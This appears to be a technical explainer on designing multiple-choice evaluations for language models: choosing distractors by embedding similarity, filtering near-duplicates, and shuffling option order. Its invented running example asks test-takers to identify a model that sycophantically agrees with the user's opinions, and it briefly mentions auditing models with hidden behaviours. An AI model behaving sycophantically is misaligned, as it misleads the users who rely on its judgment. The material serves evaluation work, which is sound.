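# Multiple-choice evaluations with distractors chosen by embedding similarity and shuffled answer positions

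## What a multiple-choice evaluation needs in order to measure anything

A multiple-choice evaluation of a language model is a set of questions, and the model must pick one answer to each from a short list. The stem is the question and any material the answer depends on. The key is the option that the evaluator scores as correct. The distractors are the wrong options, which are meant to attract a test-taker who does not know the answer.

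*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces multiple-choice testing to a Kansas reading test of 1914 and to the US Army's intelligence tests three years later. Machine scoring then brought it into schools, college admissions and driving tests. Language models are now tested in the same format. According to the paper, multiple-choice tasks made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 and 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard.

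Much of the appeal of multiple-choice evaluations is that nobody has to judge the answers. A program counts how often the model's letter matches the key. Free-text evaluations need a judge. In *AuditBench* (2026), an auditing agent investigates a model with a hidden behaviour and writes down what it thinks the behaviour is. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then decides whether the guess matches the true description. Its instructions exclude vague or general observations, but it still has to decide how vague is too vague for each guess. In a multiple-choice evaluation, whoever writes the options makes that decision in advance.

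The drawback of multiple choice is that recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could infer what a wearer of smart glasses wanted to do. GPT-4.1 picked the right goal from four options 88% of the time, but when it had to write the goal itself, it produced a relevant one only 55% of the time. A multiple-choice score therefore measures how well a model chooses among the particular options it is given, and it depends heavily on what those options are.

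The lowest meaningful score is the chance score, which is 1/k for k options, or 25% with four options and 50% with two. If a test-taker knows the answer to a share p of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, the expected score is p + (1 − p)/k. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which tests how well models choose a tutor's response to a struggling student, has four options per question. The best of its 11 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 63%, which corresponds to a p of about 51%. But the formula assumes that a guesser is equally likely to pick any of the options. A test-taker who can rule out two distractors on every question, without knowing which remaining option is right, would score about 50% by guessing.

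### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator has 200 one-line descriptions of possible language model behaviors, each paired with a transcript of a model behaving that way. (This example and its numbers are invented.) Each question shows a transcript, called the stem, and the test-taker must pick the description that fits it. In one transcript, the model gives in whenever the user states an opinion, so the correct answer, called the key, is "agrees with whatever opinion the user states".

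The three distractors come from the other descriptions. The set of texts from which an evaluator draws distractors is called a candidate pool, and it often consists of the correct answers to other questions. *PerCoR* (Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues, 2025), a Persian test of commonsense reasoning, uses such a pool to keep the quirks of machine-written text out of the options.

Three entries in the invented pool differ in how well they work as distractors. "Answers in French" is easy to reject because the transcript is in English. "Praises the user's work more than it deserves" is harder because it also describes a model that flatters, so a test-taker must notice exactly what the model gave way on to reject it. "Tells users that their views are right" is a near-duplicate of the key, so although it looks like an even better distractor, a test-taker who chose it would have understood the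 transcript.

### Measuring closeness of meaning

Sorting 200 descriptions by hand for every key is slow, and embeddings automate the first pass. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. If they had only two, each text would be an arrow on a sheet of paper, drawn from the origin to a point, and two texts would be close in meaning if their arrows pointed in nearly the same direction.

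The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. If the key has the embedding (4, 3) and the hard distractor has (5, 12), their lengths are 5 and 13 by Pythagoras, and their similarity is (4 × 5 + 3 × 12) / (5 × 13) = 56/65, or about 0.86. Because the formula divides by the lengths, only direction matters. For example, (8, 6) points the same way as (4, 3), so their similarity is exactly 1. Unrelated texts have a similarity near 0.

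| Description | Role | Invented embedding | Similarity to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with whatever opinion the user states | key | (4, 3) | 1 |
| tells users that their views are right | near-duplicate | (12, 5) | 0.97 |
| praises the user's work more than it deserves | hard distractor | (5, 12) | 0.86 |
| answers in French | easy distractor | (−3, 4) | 0 |

Choosing distractors by embedding similarity is an established practice. A survey by Alhazmi, Sheng and colleagues (2024), *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks*, lists studies from the mid-2010s that did it with embeddings of single words. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) reports an average similarity to the key of 0.53 for human-written distractors in questions about Python programming, and 0.59 for those from its own model.

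### Three requirements, and how each fails

A multiple-choice evaluation needs plausible distractors, exactly one valid option, and a score that does not depend on the order of the options. Exam writers arrived at these rules independently of machine learning. AMWA's *Best Practices for Writing Test Items*, from an association of medical writers, lists all three. ACVIM's *Question-Writing Guidelines* (2025), from a college of veterinary specialists, state that a correct answer must be absolutely correct and that incorrect ones "should look correct to the less knowledgeable".

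Distractors are most likely to be implausible when the evaluator draws them at random. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes a question that asked for a European country and whose distractors were random answers to other questions. None of the distractors was a location, so a model could answer correctly just by recognizing which option was a country.

Veerabadran and colleagues measured how much distractor similarity matters. For each recording, they built one question with distractors similar to the key and one with dissimilar distractors. For example, when the key was a search for how to train a dog to sit, a similar distractor was a search for how to take care of a tree, and a dissimilar one was adding chicken tenderloins to a grocery list. On the part of the data that people also answered, human accuracy fell from 97% with dissimilar distractors to 93% with similar ones,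 while the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 84%. Similar distractors therefore widened the gap between people and the model from 6 points to 9. This fits the idea that plausible distractors mislead test-takers who have not understood the scene. In *CHARM* (2026), a role-play benchmark, models also did worse on the fifth of questions with distractors closest to the key than on the fifth with distractors farthest from it. This is weaker evidence because the two groups contain different questions, which could differ in other respects.

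The second requirement fails when a distractor is also right. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber reproduce a commonsense question about how Ash will feel after failing a test, retaking it and doing well. The answer key lists "accomplished", but the other two options, "relieved" and "proud", are also reasonable. They cite a study in which people rated a distractor as the most plausible option on more than 20% of commonsense questions. If one item in five has a second valid option, a test-taker who understands everything but has to guess between the two valid options will score 90% on average, and the missing 10% will look like ignorance.

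Validity also depends on the stem. If the model in the invented transcript overpraises a user's bad sonnet, the distractor "Praises the user's work more than it deserves" becomes a second right answer. Comparing the options with one another will not reveal this.

Automatic checks for questions with more than one correct answer have been poor. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews a tool that looks for 19 kinds of flaw in exam questions. Human raters had marked 12 of 271 questions as having more than one correct answer. On this flaw, the tool's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) was no higher than 0.46 in any subject. With only 12 cases the figure is rough, but it gives little reason to leave the check to a program alone.

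A multiple-choice evaluation needs its correct answers spread evenly across the answer positions, and a careless evaluator can get this wrong without changing the content of any question. If the code lists the correct answer first and then appends three retrieved distractors, every correct answer is at A. A model that always answers A would score 100% on that test and 25% on one with the correct answers spread evenly. Real models rarely behave this simply. More often, a mild preference for a position in the list, or for the letter attached to it, decides the answer when the model is unsure.

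An evaluator can detect such a preference by asking the same question several times with the options in different orders. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes. *Maya a1* (2026) reports it for 951 questions with three or more options. A control version of its model, without option shuffling, changed its answer on 11.4% of them. Its accuracy averaged over all the orders was 86.6%, which does not show how often its answers changed. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compared several ways of making models less sensitive to order and found that greater stability did not reliably bring greater accuracy, so an evaluator has to measure both.

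*Maya a1* notes that the flip rate never falls to zero on ambiguous questions. A model that has to choose between "agrees with whatever opinion the user states" and "tells users that their views are right" has no good reason to prefer either, and may well pick whichever comes first. The flips are then partly due to the item rather than the model, so an evaluator who wants to measure sensitivity to order has to deal with near-duplicate options beforehand.

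### From pool to score

The method therefore runs in a fixed order. The evaluator embeds all 200 descriptions and retrieves the ones closest to each key. The evaluator then removes near-duplicates and, after that, checks for clues, meaning anything in the wording or choice of the options that reveals the key to someone who has not read the transcript. The evaluator shuffles the options only after these steps, because removing or rewording one after the shuffle could upset the balance of positions. Finally, a program scores the model's choices against the keys and compares the result with chance.

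*TutorCaseBench* uses nearly the same procedure. Its pipeline embeds descriptions of teaching situations and selects the ten best candidate distractors for each key. Gemini 3.1 Pro then picks three of them, a step meant to exclude paraphrases of valid answers, which embedding similarity alone does not reliably identify. The same model rewrites all four options, including the key, to match in vocabulary, length and tone. Finally, the pipeline shuffles the options with a fixed random seed so that anyone can reproduce the order.

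That second model is needed because the retrieval step can return correct answers in different words. In the table of invented values, a search for the descriptions most similar to "agrees with whatever opinion the user states" returns "tells users that their views are right" before anything usable. The embeddings are working correctly, since the near-duplicate is closer in meaning. But plausible wrong answers and reworded right answers both lie close to the key, and cosine similarity cannot distinguish them. Veerabadran and colleagues describe the problem as finding challenging distractors "without inadvertently choosing positives".

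Evaluators have handled this in different ways. *Can Pre-trained Language Models Interpret Similes as Smart as Human?* (2022) took the three most similar candidates and had three people label each one to make sure it was wrong. *RRS-10K* (2026), a test on satellite and aerial images, ranks candidates by their similarity to the image and discards the least similar as too easy and the most similar as too easily confused with the right answer. Having a language model write new distractors does not avoid the problem. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined MMLU-Pro, a revision of a widely used knowledge test with distractors written by a model. The new distractors had lowered accuracy as intended, but some were implausible, and some questions now had more than one correct answer.

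It is hard to tell from model scores whether a search for similar distractors has gone too far, because accuracy falls both when the distractors are better and when some of them are right. An experiment by Alikhani and colleagues helps separate the two cases. They took HellaSwag, an English test in which the model picks the best continuation of a passage, and replaced its distractors with continuations from other questions. For the first version, they drew from the ten candidates with the highest similarity scores. For the second, they skipped the top three and drew from the next twenty. The two models they tested lost 14 to 16 points on the first version and 5 to 7 on the second. Human accuracy, measured on samples of 200 questions, fell from 90% on the original to 83% on the first version and 89.5% on the second.

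The human figures are the informative ones. Seven points on 200 questions is only 14 questions, and some of those may have been difficult without being defective. Still, nearly all of the human loss disappeared once the three nearest candidates were excluded, as one would expect if they included valid continuations. Skipping a fixed number of neighbours is crude, however. In the invented pool, if the key has only one near-duplicate, the rule removes "tells users that their views are right" and probably "praises the user's work more than it deserves" too.

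## Choosing plausible wrong options by embedding similarity

To find distractors for a key, an evaluator needs a candidate pool, an embedding model and a reference text that the distractors should resemble. A program embeds the 200 descriptions once and stores the results. For each question, it computes the cosine similarity between the reference and every stored embedding, then returns the few most similar candidates. If the key is the reference, the program has to skip it, because it always ranks first with a similarity of 1.

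If the program scales every embedding to length 1 in advance, the cosine of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The invented pool has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs of descriptions, and a laptop can compare them all in well under a second.

The ranking returns the nearest candidates in the pool, even if none of them is close to the key. Suppose one of the 200 descriptions is "ends every message with a haiku" and nothing else in the pool concerns poetry or the endings of messages. The program still returns three distractors, but their similarities to the key might be around 0.2, and a test-taker could dismiss them as easily as random ones. The difficulty of a question therefore depends partly on how many descriptions in the pool are similar to its key. Storing the similarities along with the distractors makes weak sets easy to find later.

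### What the candidates should resemble

The reference can be the key, the stem, or both joined. To see how much the choice matters, suppose the user in the invented transcript is writing a story set in Paris. She gives her opinion of each chapter, and the model changes its view to match hers every time. Most of the transcript's words are about a writer, her story and Paris, and few are about agreement. Let the transcript have the invented embedding (0, 1), and let the descriptions keep their earlier embeddings.

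| Candidate | Similarity to the key | Similarity to the stem | Similarity to both joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| tells users that their views are right | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| praises the user's work more than it deserves | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| answers in French | 0 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

To join the two references, the program scales both embeddings to length 1 and adds them. If k is the scaled key, s the scaled stem and c a candidate, then

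cos(c, k + s) = (cos(c, k) + cos(c, s)) / |k + s|

where |k + s| is the length of the sum, here 1.79. For "answers in French" this gives (0 + 0.80) / 1.79 = 0.45. The divisor is the same for every candidate, so the joined reference produces the same order as the average of the two separate similarities. An evaluator who trusts one reference more can give it a larger weight.

When the key is the reference, the search doesn't use the transcript, so it returns the same distractors for every transcript with that key. It also returns the near-duplicate first.

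When the stem is the reference, the search favors options that resemble the topic of the conversation. "Answers in French" moves from last place to second because the story is set in Paris, although anyone who sees that the transcript is in English will reject it at once. Long transcripts make this worse because a single embedding represents thousands of words, nearly all of them about the user's topic.

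A search by stem also favours distractors that are also correct, because a description may be close to the stem when it is true of the stem's subject. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, left the stem out of their searches for a similar reason. They were measuring how much text in a large collection relates to each option, and the word "France" in a stem would have retrieved extra passages about Paris, the correct answer.

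Joining the references works best in this small example, because the usable distractor comes first and the near-duplicate drops to 0.76. An early experiment on medical questions showed that real embeddings give less favorable results.

### Medical licensing questions

Guides for exam writers recommend distractors that resemble the correct answer in content and structure. In *Automatic Distractor Suggestion for Multiple-Choice Tests Using Concept Embeddings and Information Retrieval*, Ha and Yaneva (2018) automated the search for such distractors, using 1,810 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Their embeddings represented medical concepts, such as drugs and diseases, and came from a model trained to predict the contexts in which each concept appears in medical papers.

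They first checked whether human-written distractors lie near the key. In the larger of their two question sets, these distractors had an average similarity of 0.41 to the key, against 0.03 for random pairs of concepts. Options of all kinds had an average similarity of 0.30 to the stem, against 0.02 for random concepts. So the advice to exam writers is reflected in these similarities. But the distractors' similarity to the key varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.17 and a few values below zero, so good exam writers evidently do not just choose the nearest concept.

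The similarity scores also depend on the embeddings. With a second set, trained on news articles, distractors averaged 0.34 and random pairs 0.09. An evaluator who changes the embedding model therefore has to reset any similarity threshold.

Ha and Yaneva then measured how many of the human-written distractors the search could recover. The program added the embeddings of a question's stem and key and ranked concepts of the same semantic type as the key by their similarity to the sum. Its top 20 candidates contained about 17% of the human-written distractors that the vocabulary covered. This is far better than chance, since ten random candidates per question produced one match across the whole smaller question set.

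In one question, a man with a peptic ulcer has a sudden attack of gout, and the test-taker must choose a drug for the acute symptoms. The key is colchicine. The concepts nearest to the joined reference were mostly chemical relatives of colchicine, such as demecolcine, lumicolchicine and an entry called "colchicine analog". None of the ten nearest concepts was among the exam's own distractors. Even with the stem added, the search still favored chemical similarity to the key over relevance to treating gout.

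Ha and Yaneva improved the results with a second step. They took the 500 nearest concepts, searched a collection of medical abstracts using the stem as the query, and moved up the concepts that appeared in the best-matching abstracts. The top 20 now contained 24% of the human-written distractors in the smaller question set and 20% in the larger. For the gout question, the new top ten included probenecid and sulfinpyrazone, both of which the exam writers had chosen as distractors.

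The new list also included indomethacin, which the exam writers had not used. It is a common treatment for acute gout but dangerous for someone with a peptic ulcer, so a student who overlooks the ulcer might well choose it. Scoring the list by its matches with human distractors counts this good suggestion as a failure. The list was also flawed because it contained both probenecid and Benemid, a brand name for the same drug, and a test-taker who notices that they are identical can rule out both.

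*A Natural-Language-Processing-Based Procedure for Generating Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions* describes a later procedure for the same examination. The procedure searched a bank of existing questions instead of a medical vocabulary. For about half the questions, at least one of the top three candidates exactly matched a human-written distractor. The gap between this result and Ha and Yaneva's 20% is smaller than it looks, because their figure is a share of distractors rather than of questions. Still, a question bank is a natural source of candidates, since everything in it has already been used as an option.

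In both projects, a person chooses from wrong options suggested by a program. Ha and Yaneva acknowledge that a suggested option may also be correct, and they rely on the exam writer to notice. Evaluations of language models often have thousands of questions and no exam writer, so they depend more on the ranking itself to exclude such options.

### Penalising closeness to the key

The ranking in *TutorCaseBench* penalises candidates for being close to the key. Each of its conversations is based on a published case study. The key is a strategy that worked for the student in question, and the candidates are strategies that worked for other students. The pipeline embeds the learning context, the student's behaviour and the strategy separately, and gives each candidate the score

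score = context similarity × (1 − behaviour similarity) × (1 − highest intervention similarity)

The first factor is high when the candidate comes from a similar setting, such as a one-to-one maths lesson. The second is high when the other student had a different problem. For the third, the program compares the candidate with every strategy known to have worked for the student in the question, and subtracts the highest similarity from 1. It checks them all because a distractor that paraphrases any of them would also be right.

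In an invented example, a candidate with a context similarity of 0.8, a behaviour similarity of 0.3 and a highest intervention similarity of 0.4 scores 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336. A paraphrase of the key with the same first two values but a highest intervention similarity of 0.95 scores 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.028, a twelfth as much. In a large pool, the paraphrase is unlikely to reach the top ten.

This protection depends on the embedding model assigning a high similarity to paraphrases. If two wordings of the same strategy have a similarity of only 0.7, the paraphrase scores 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.168, half the good candidate's score, and may well be selected as a distractor.

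The formula can favor easy distractors over hard ones, because its third factor is largest when a candidate has nothing in common with the key. In the invented pool, that factor would be 0.03 for "tells users that their views are right", 0.14 for "praises the user's work more than it deserves" and 1 for "answers in French". If the other two factors were equal, the easy distractor about French would score seven times as high as the hard one about praise. The formula avoids near-duplicates partly by giving up the distractors that require the finest distinctions, and it relies on the shared setting to keep the rest plausible.

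To keep the candidates distinct, the pipeline also excludes strategies from the same paper or the same group of students, and it keeps only the best candidate from each scenario.

Gemini 3.1 Pro picks three distractors from the ten best candidates. It may reject a candidate only if the action is impossible in the setting or is essentially a rewording of a strategy that worked for the student. Gemini is given the conversation and the list of successful strategies, so it can catch paraphrases that the embeddings missed. But it must return exactly three distractors, so if fewer than three candidates are acceptable, it fills the gaps with the least bad of the rejected ones and flags them. A reworded successful strategy can therefore appear as a wrong option even after Gemini has rejected it. Anyone copying the design could instead drop the flagged questions, which would make the test smaller.

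In the final rewrite, Gemini is instructed to keep the method in each option unchanged, trim long options before padding short ones, and add no claims about how well a strategy works. Without this rewrite, an option taken from another case might mention the wrong subject or classroom, and a model could reject it for that reason alone.

### Distractors of graded difficulty

*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both the key and the stem as references in each question. The questions are built from 6,885 sets of wikiHow instructions. In one task, the model receives every step except the last and must pick the missing step from four options. In another, the missing step can be anywhere in the sequence. The distractors are steps from other instructions, which the researchers ranked by cosine similarity, using embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Each question has one distractor from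 each of three tiers.

| Tier | How the search finds the distractor | Equivalent in the invented pool |
|---|---|---|
| Step-similar | the step most similar to the missing one, from another task | the description nearest to the key |
| In-category | the step most similar to the instructions as a whole, from the same category | the description nearest to the transcript, among those about flattery and agreement |
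| Out-of-category | the same search, in a different category | the description nearest to the transcript, among all other kinds of behaviour |

With this design, a wrong answer can indicate what the model misunderstood. A model that picks the out-of-category distractor has probably not understood the subject at all. If it picks the step-similar distractor, it may have understood the subject but confused two closely related actions.

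The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right last step 79% of the time and the right missing step 78% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76% and 74%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, scored 22% and 26%, about what guessing would give. Rahmani and colleagues describe the step-similar distractors as the hardest, but they report accuracy only for whole questions, which does not show whether the three tiers differ in difficulty. Counting how often models chose distractors from each tier would show this, because equally attractive tiers would each account for about a third of the wrong answers.

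Distractors in the step-similar tier are also the most likely to be correct answers themselves. For example, the second step in one set of instructions for checking how long a Linux computer has been running is to type "uptime -p". When a model generated just "uptime" in a different task, the judge accepted it because the command still provides the information. If the search found "uptime" in another article and used it as a distractor, the question would have two correct answers. Taking distractors from other tasks makes such cases rarer but doesn't rule them out, so evaluators often add an upper limit on similarity or a check for entailment.

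### Whether similar distractors make questions harder

All these methods assume that more similar distractors are harder to reject. *CHARM* provides some support for this by comparing questions with the most and the least similar distractors. Across six models, accuracy was lower on the questions with the most similar distractors, with drops ranging from 1.8 points for a Qwen3 model to 16.3 for a Llama model. GPT-4o fell from 80% to 76%.

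But the comparison is observational, and the way *CHARM* made its distractors may have linked their similarity to other features of the questions. A language model wrote the first four distractors for each question by making small edits to the correct answer. A small edit changes a long, detailed answer less than a short one, so questions with detailed answers probably have more similar distractors. Those questions may also ask about more obscure facts. The agreement among the six models does not rule out such a link, because they all answered the same questions.

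In almost half of *CHARM*'s questions, the key is a fixed refusal because the character should not know the answer. If the comparison includes those questions, similarity to the key measures how closely a distractor resembles "I cannot answer that question", which has little to do with how plausible the distractor is.

Veerabadran and colleagues avoided these problems in their smart-glasses experiment by changing only the distractors. The drop they found is therefore stronger evidence than *CHARM*'s, although it comes from a different kind of task.

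The evaluator can easily run the same experiment on the invented pool by using each of the 200 transcripts twice, once with near distractors and once with random ones. Suppose a model gets 30 transcripts right only with the random distractors and 10 right only with the near ones. Its accuracy is (30 − 10) / 200 = 10 percentage points lower with near distractors. If b and c are the two counts and n is the number of transcripts, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, which here is √38 / 200, or about 3 points. The drop is more than three times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The evaluator still has to check whether any of the near distractors are also right answers.

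### Selecting distractors or writing them

The alternative to searching a pool is to have a language model write the distractors. In *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) trained Llama models to do this, using about 100,000 existing questions. Their model receives a question and its correct answer and writes three wrong answers. A filter then removes distractors that repeat the correct answer or each other, and the model generates again until three are left.

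They tested it by replacing all the distractors in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and running 21 models on the old and new versions. The models ranked almost the same on both, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99 (1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and about 0 means they are unrelated). Accuracy was about 5 points lower on average with the new distractors.

The high correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the models' scores ranged from about 25%, which is chance, to 80%. With a range that wide, almost any sensible set of distractors would leave the order mostly intact. The correlation is also a poor way to detect faulty questions. If one question in twenty had gained a second right answer, every competent model would lose a few points and the order would stay roughly the same. Byun and Choi read the output and found that when the correct answer was "all of these", their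 model sometimes wrote options that were wrong, which made "all of these" wrong as well.

A model that writes distractors is not limited to the pool. For the haiku behaviour, it could write "ends every message with a limerick", which is not among the 200 descriptions. It can also adjust a distractor to a particular transcript. But nobody has checked a newly written option, whereas a distractor from the pool is at least a true description of some other transcript, in the same style as the key.

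Selecting distractors from a pool of keys also makes the correct answer less likely to stand out as the best-known option. Zotos and colleagues tested whether a test-taker could beat chance by always choosing the option with the most related text in a large collection. For each question, they retrieved Wikipedia passages using only the options, assigned each passage to the option it most resembled, and chose the option with the most passages. This strategy beat guessing by up to 9 percentage points, which suggests that exam writers tend to ask about well-known things and then look for lesser-known alternatives.

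Distractors written by language models often showed a pattern similar to that of expert-written ones, so having a model write them does not solve the problem. When distractors are drawn from the keys (correct answers) of other questions, each text can be the right answer to one question and a wrong answer to others. If every text served as a distractor equally often, the keys could not be better known than the distractors, because they would be the same texts. But similarity search selects some texts more often than others, so the evaluator still has to test for remaining clues.

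### Closeness of topic and likely mistakes

A good distractor is one that somebody would choose by mistake. Cosine similarity measures how closely two texts match in topic, which often differs from how plausible a distractor is.

Suppose the invented pool also contained "disagrees with whatever opinion the user states". It shares nearly all its words with the key, and most embedding models would place the two close together, but hardly anyone who had read the transcript would choose it. "Loses track of what it said earlier" is a better distractor, though it has little in common with the key. The model in the transcript reverses its position after the user states an opinion, and a hasty reader could easily attribute that to poor memory. A search by similarity to the key would probably rank this distractor far below the first.

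Banawan, Huynh and colleagues, in *Engineering a Semantic Topicality Instrument for Multiple-Choice Question Quality Control*, measured how well similarity tracks even the simpler quality of being on topic. Two experts rated the 80 options of 20 reading-comprehension questions for relevance to the passage's main ideas. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with the cosine similarity between each option and a summary of those ideas. Two simple measures of shared words each reached 0.55, so the embeddings had no advantage on this test. They did better at separating relevant options from irrelevant ones. A randomly chosen relevant option had a higher similarity than a randomly chosen irrelevant one about 90% of the time.

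The researchers set a threshold of 0.384, halfway between the average similarity of the correct answers and that of the distractors. Experts had rated every option above the threshold as relevant, but half of the relevant options fell below it. Used as a filter for distractors, it would discard many usable ones. The value is also based on only 20 questions and one embedding model, so it is not a guide for other tests.

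The similarity scores correlated only weakly with whether an option was right, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.27. One false option, that King James II "successfully implemented a Catholic monarchy", had a similarity of 0.67 to the summary. "Experience is not necessary at all" scored 0.07, perhaps because it is short and contains few of the passage's terms, but a reader who had misunderstood the passage could still believe it.

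Distractors based on real errors can be easy for a language model to rule out. In a second, two-option version of *TutorCaseBench*, each question pairs a strategy that worked for the student with one that a teacher tried with the same student and that failed. The 11 models scored between 86% and 93% on this version. After a correction for guessing, the weakest model scored about 72%, while the best model scored about 51% on the four-option version, where the distractors are good strategies from other cases.

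Perhaps the models were trained on enough writing about teaching to recognise a bad strategy, but find it harder to tell which good one suits a particular student. Some of the borrowed strategies might also have worked. Nobody tried them on the students in question, and *TutorCaseBench* does not claim that the distractors would have failed.

On the four-option version, all 11 models missed the same 17.5% of the 2,537 questions, and on 40% of those (about 180 questions) they all chose the same distractor. If the models had picked among the three distractors at random, the chance of such agreement on any one question would be 1 in 59,049. Something about these distractors attracts models from several companies. The models may share a misconception, or the distractor may be as good an answer as the key, and someone has to read the question to tell which.

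Trial runs also help identify weak distractors. Ha and Yaneva cite an analysis of a nursing exam with 1,542 human-written distractors, in which only 52% worked as intended and 10% were never chosen. If professional exam writers misjudge what will tempt their students that often, an evaluator should expect any automatic method to produce some distractors that no one chooses, and replace them after a first run.

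A trial run can also supply a better reference text. The evaluator shows the 200 transcripts to a few weaker models or hurried readers and asks them to describe the behaviour in their own words. Some of the answers will be wrong, and the evaluator can repeat the earlier procedure with one of these as the reference. If someone writes that the assistant "keeps forgetting its own advice", a search for the most similar description should find "loses track of what it said earlier".

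## Keeping one valid answer by removing near-duplicates

If each of the 200 descriptions in the invented pool has exactly one paraphrase among the others, three distractors drawn at random will include the key's paraphrase with probability 3/199, or 1.5%. About three of the 200 questions would then have a second valid answer. The three descriptions nearest the key will almost always include its paraphrase, because a paraphrase is usually the nearest text. Choosing distractors by similarity would therefore give nearly all the questions a second valid answer.

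### What a second right answer costs

Let d be the share of questions in which one distractor is also right. A model that knows everything and picks evenly between the two right options scores 1 − d/2, which is 95% at d = 10%. With four options, a model that knows the answer to a share p of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest scores

p(1 − d/2) + (1 − p)/4

Accuracy on guessed questions doesn't change, because the key is still one of four options. The total loss is therefore pd/2, where p is the share of answers the model knows and d is the share of faulty questions, so the loss grows with p. At d = 10%, a model that knows every answer loses 5 points and a model that knows half of them loses 2.5, which shrinks the gap between them from 37.5 points to 35.

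Two distractors can also duplicate each other, as probenecid and Benemid did. A test-taker can then reject both without reading the transcript, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%.

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests*, want diverse distractors partly because options that say the same thing can be eliminated, but one of their experiments seems to conflict with this. They had ChatGPT rewrite the distractors of a large set of school and college reading tests. A reading-comprehension model that scored 85% on the originals scored 75% when the new distractors were more diverse and 62% when they were less diverse. However, that model scores each option separately, so it could not detect that two options said the same thing. Some of the less diverse distractors may also have become so similar to the key that they were correct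 too. A language model that reads all the options in one prompt can compare them and eliminate those that say the same thing.

An evaluator who finds a second right answer after the run can accept either option, but random guessing will then get that question right 50% of the time.

### Duplicate, entailed and overlapping options

A candidate can be "too similar" to the key in several ways, and each harms the question differently. The next table separates these ways by entailment. The key is again "agrees with whatever opinion the user states", and two of the candidates are newly invented.

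| Relation to the key | Candidate | Effect on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other (duplicate) | tells users that their views are right | two right answers |
| The key entails the candidate | lets the user's opinions affect its answers | two right answers |
| The candidate entails the key | agrees with whatever opinion the user states and apologises for its own | one right answer, but logic rules the candidate out |
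| Neither entails the other (overlap) | praises the user's work more than it deserves | depends on the transcript |

The problem with the third row is easy to overlook. If the model in the transcript never apologises, the candidate is wrong, as a distractor should be. But if the candidate were right, the key would be right too, so a test-taker who assumes only one answer is right can rule out the candidate immediately.

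Good distractors usually overlap with the correct answer. Whether an overlapping candidate is wrong depends on the transcript, as in the earlier example of the bad sonnet.

Even published tests can contain identical options. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, audited 1,682 software engineering questions from APTBench, a test for models that have not yet had their final training. In one question, options A and C both read "I need to run the script again", but only A counted as correct. Comparing the options as strings would have caught this. Their automated review marked 43% of the questions as invalid, including some with a wrong answer key.

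APTBench still ranked models well. Across ten models, average scores on its software tasks had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with how well the finished versions of those models later repaired real software. But as with Byun and Choi's rewritten test, a sensible ranking doesn't show that each question has only one right answer.

### The UCS-Bench pipeline

*Keep It in Mind* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fullest descriptions of a procedure for removing near-duplicates. Its test, UCS-Bench, has about 8,100 questions on videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view (for example, where the kitchen is relative to the wearer now). Yes-or-no and counting questions get their distractors by simpler rules. For each remaining question, the pipeline looks for four distractors among the answers to other questions.

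1. The program joins each question to its answer, embeds the joined text with a model called all-mpnet-base-v2, and finds the nearest neighbours within the same category, subcategory and question type. The neighbours' answers become the candidates.
2. It embeds the answers alone and keeps the candidates whose cosine similarity to the key lies between 0.25 and 0.92.
3. A natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one sentence entails another, compares each candidate with the key. The program rejects the candidate if the probability reaches 0.7 in either direction.
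4. A cross-encoder, a model that reads two texts together and returns one score, rates how well each candidate suits the question. Low scorers drop out.
5. The program repeats the entailment check between distractors, with the same limit of 0.7.
6. It picks distractors one at a time, trading relevance to the question against similarity to the distractors it already has.

In the invented pool, the band in step 2 would work as intended, removing "tells users that their views are right" (0.97) and "answers in French" (0) and keeping "praises the user's work more than it deserves" (0.86). Step 3 is meant to catch duplicates and entailed options with lower similarities. It checks entailment in both directions, so it covers the first three rows of the table above.

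For step 6, let q be the question, c a candidate, R(q, c) the relevance score and S the set of distractors chosen so far. The program takes the candidate with the highest value of

λ R(q, c) − (1 − λ) max cos(c, s), where the maximum is over all s in S

and λ = 0.7. Suppose one candidate has a relevance of 0.9 but a similarity of 0.95 to a distractor already in the set. It scores 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.345. A less relevant candidate, with 0.7 and a highest similarity of 0.3, scores 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40 and wins. The value of λ only has this meaning if the two scores have comparable ranges. If relevance ran from −10 to 10, the similarity term, which is never larger than 0.3, would hardly ever change the choice.

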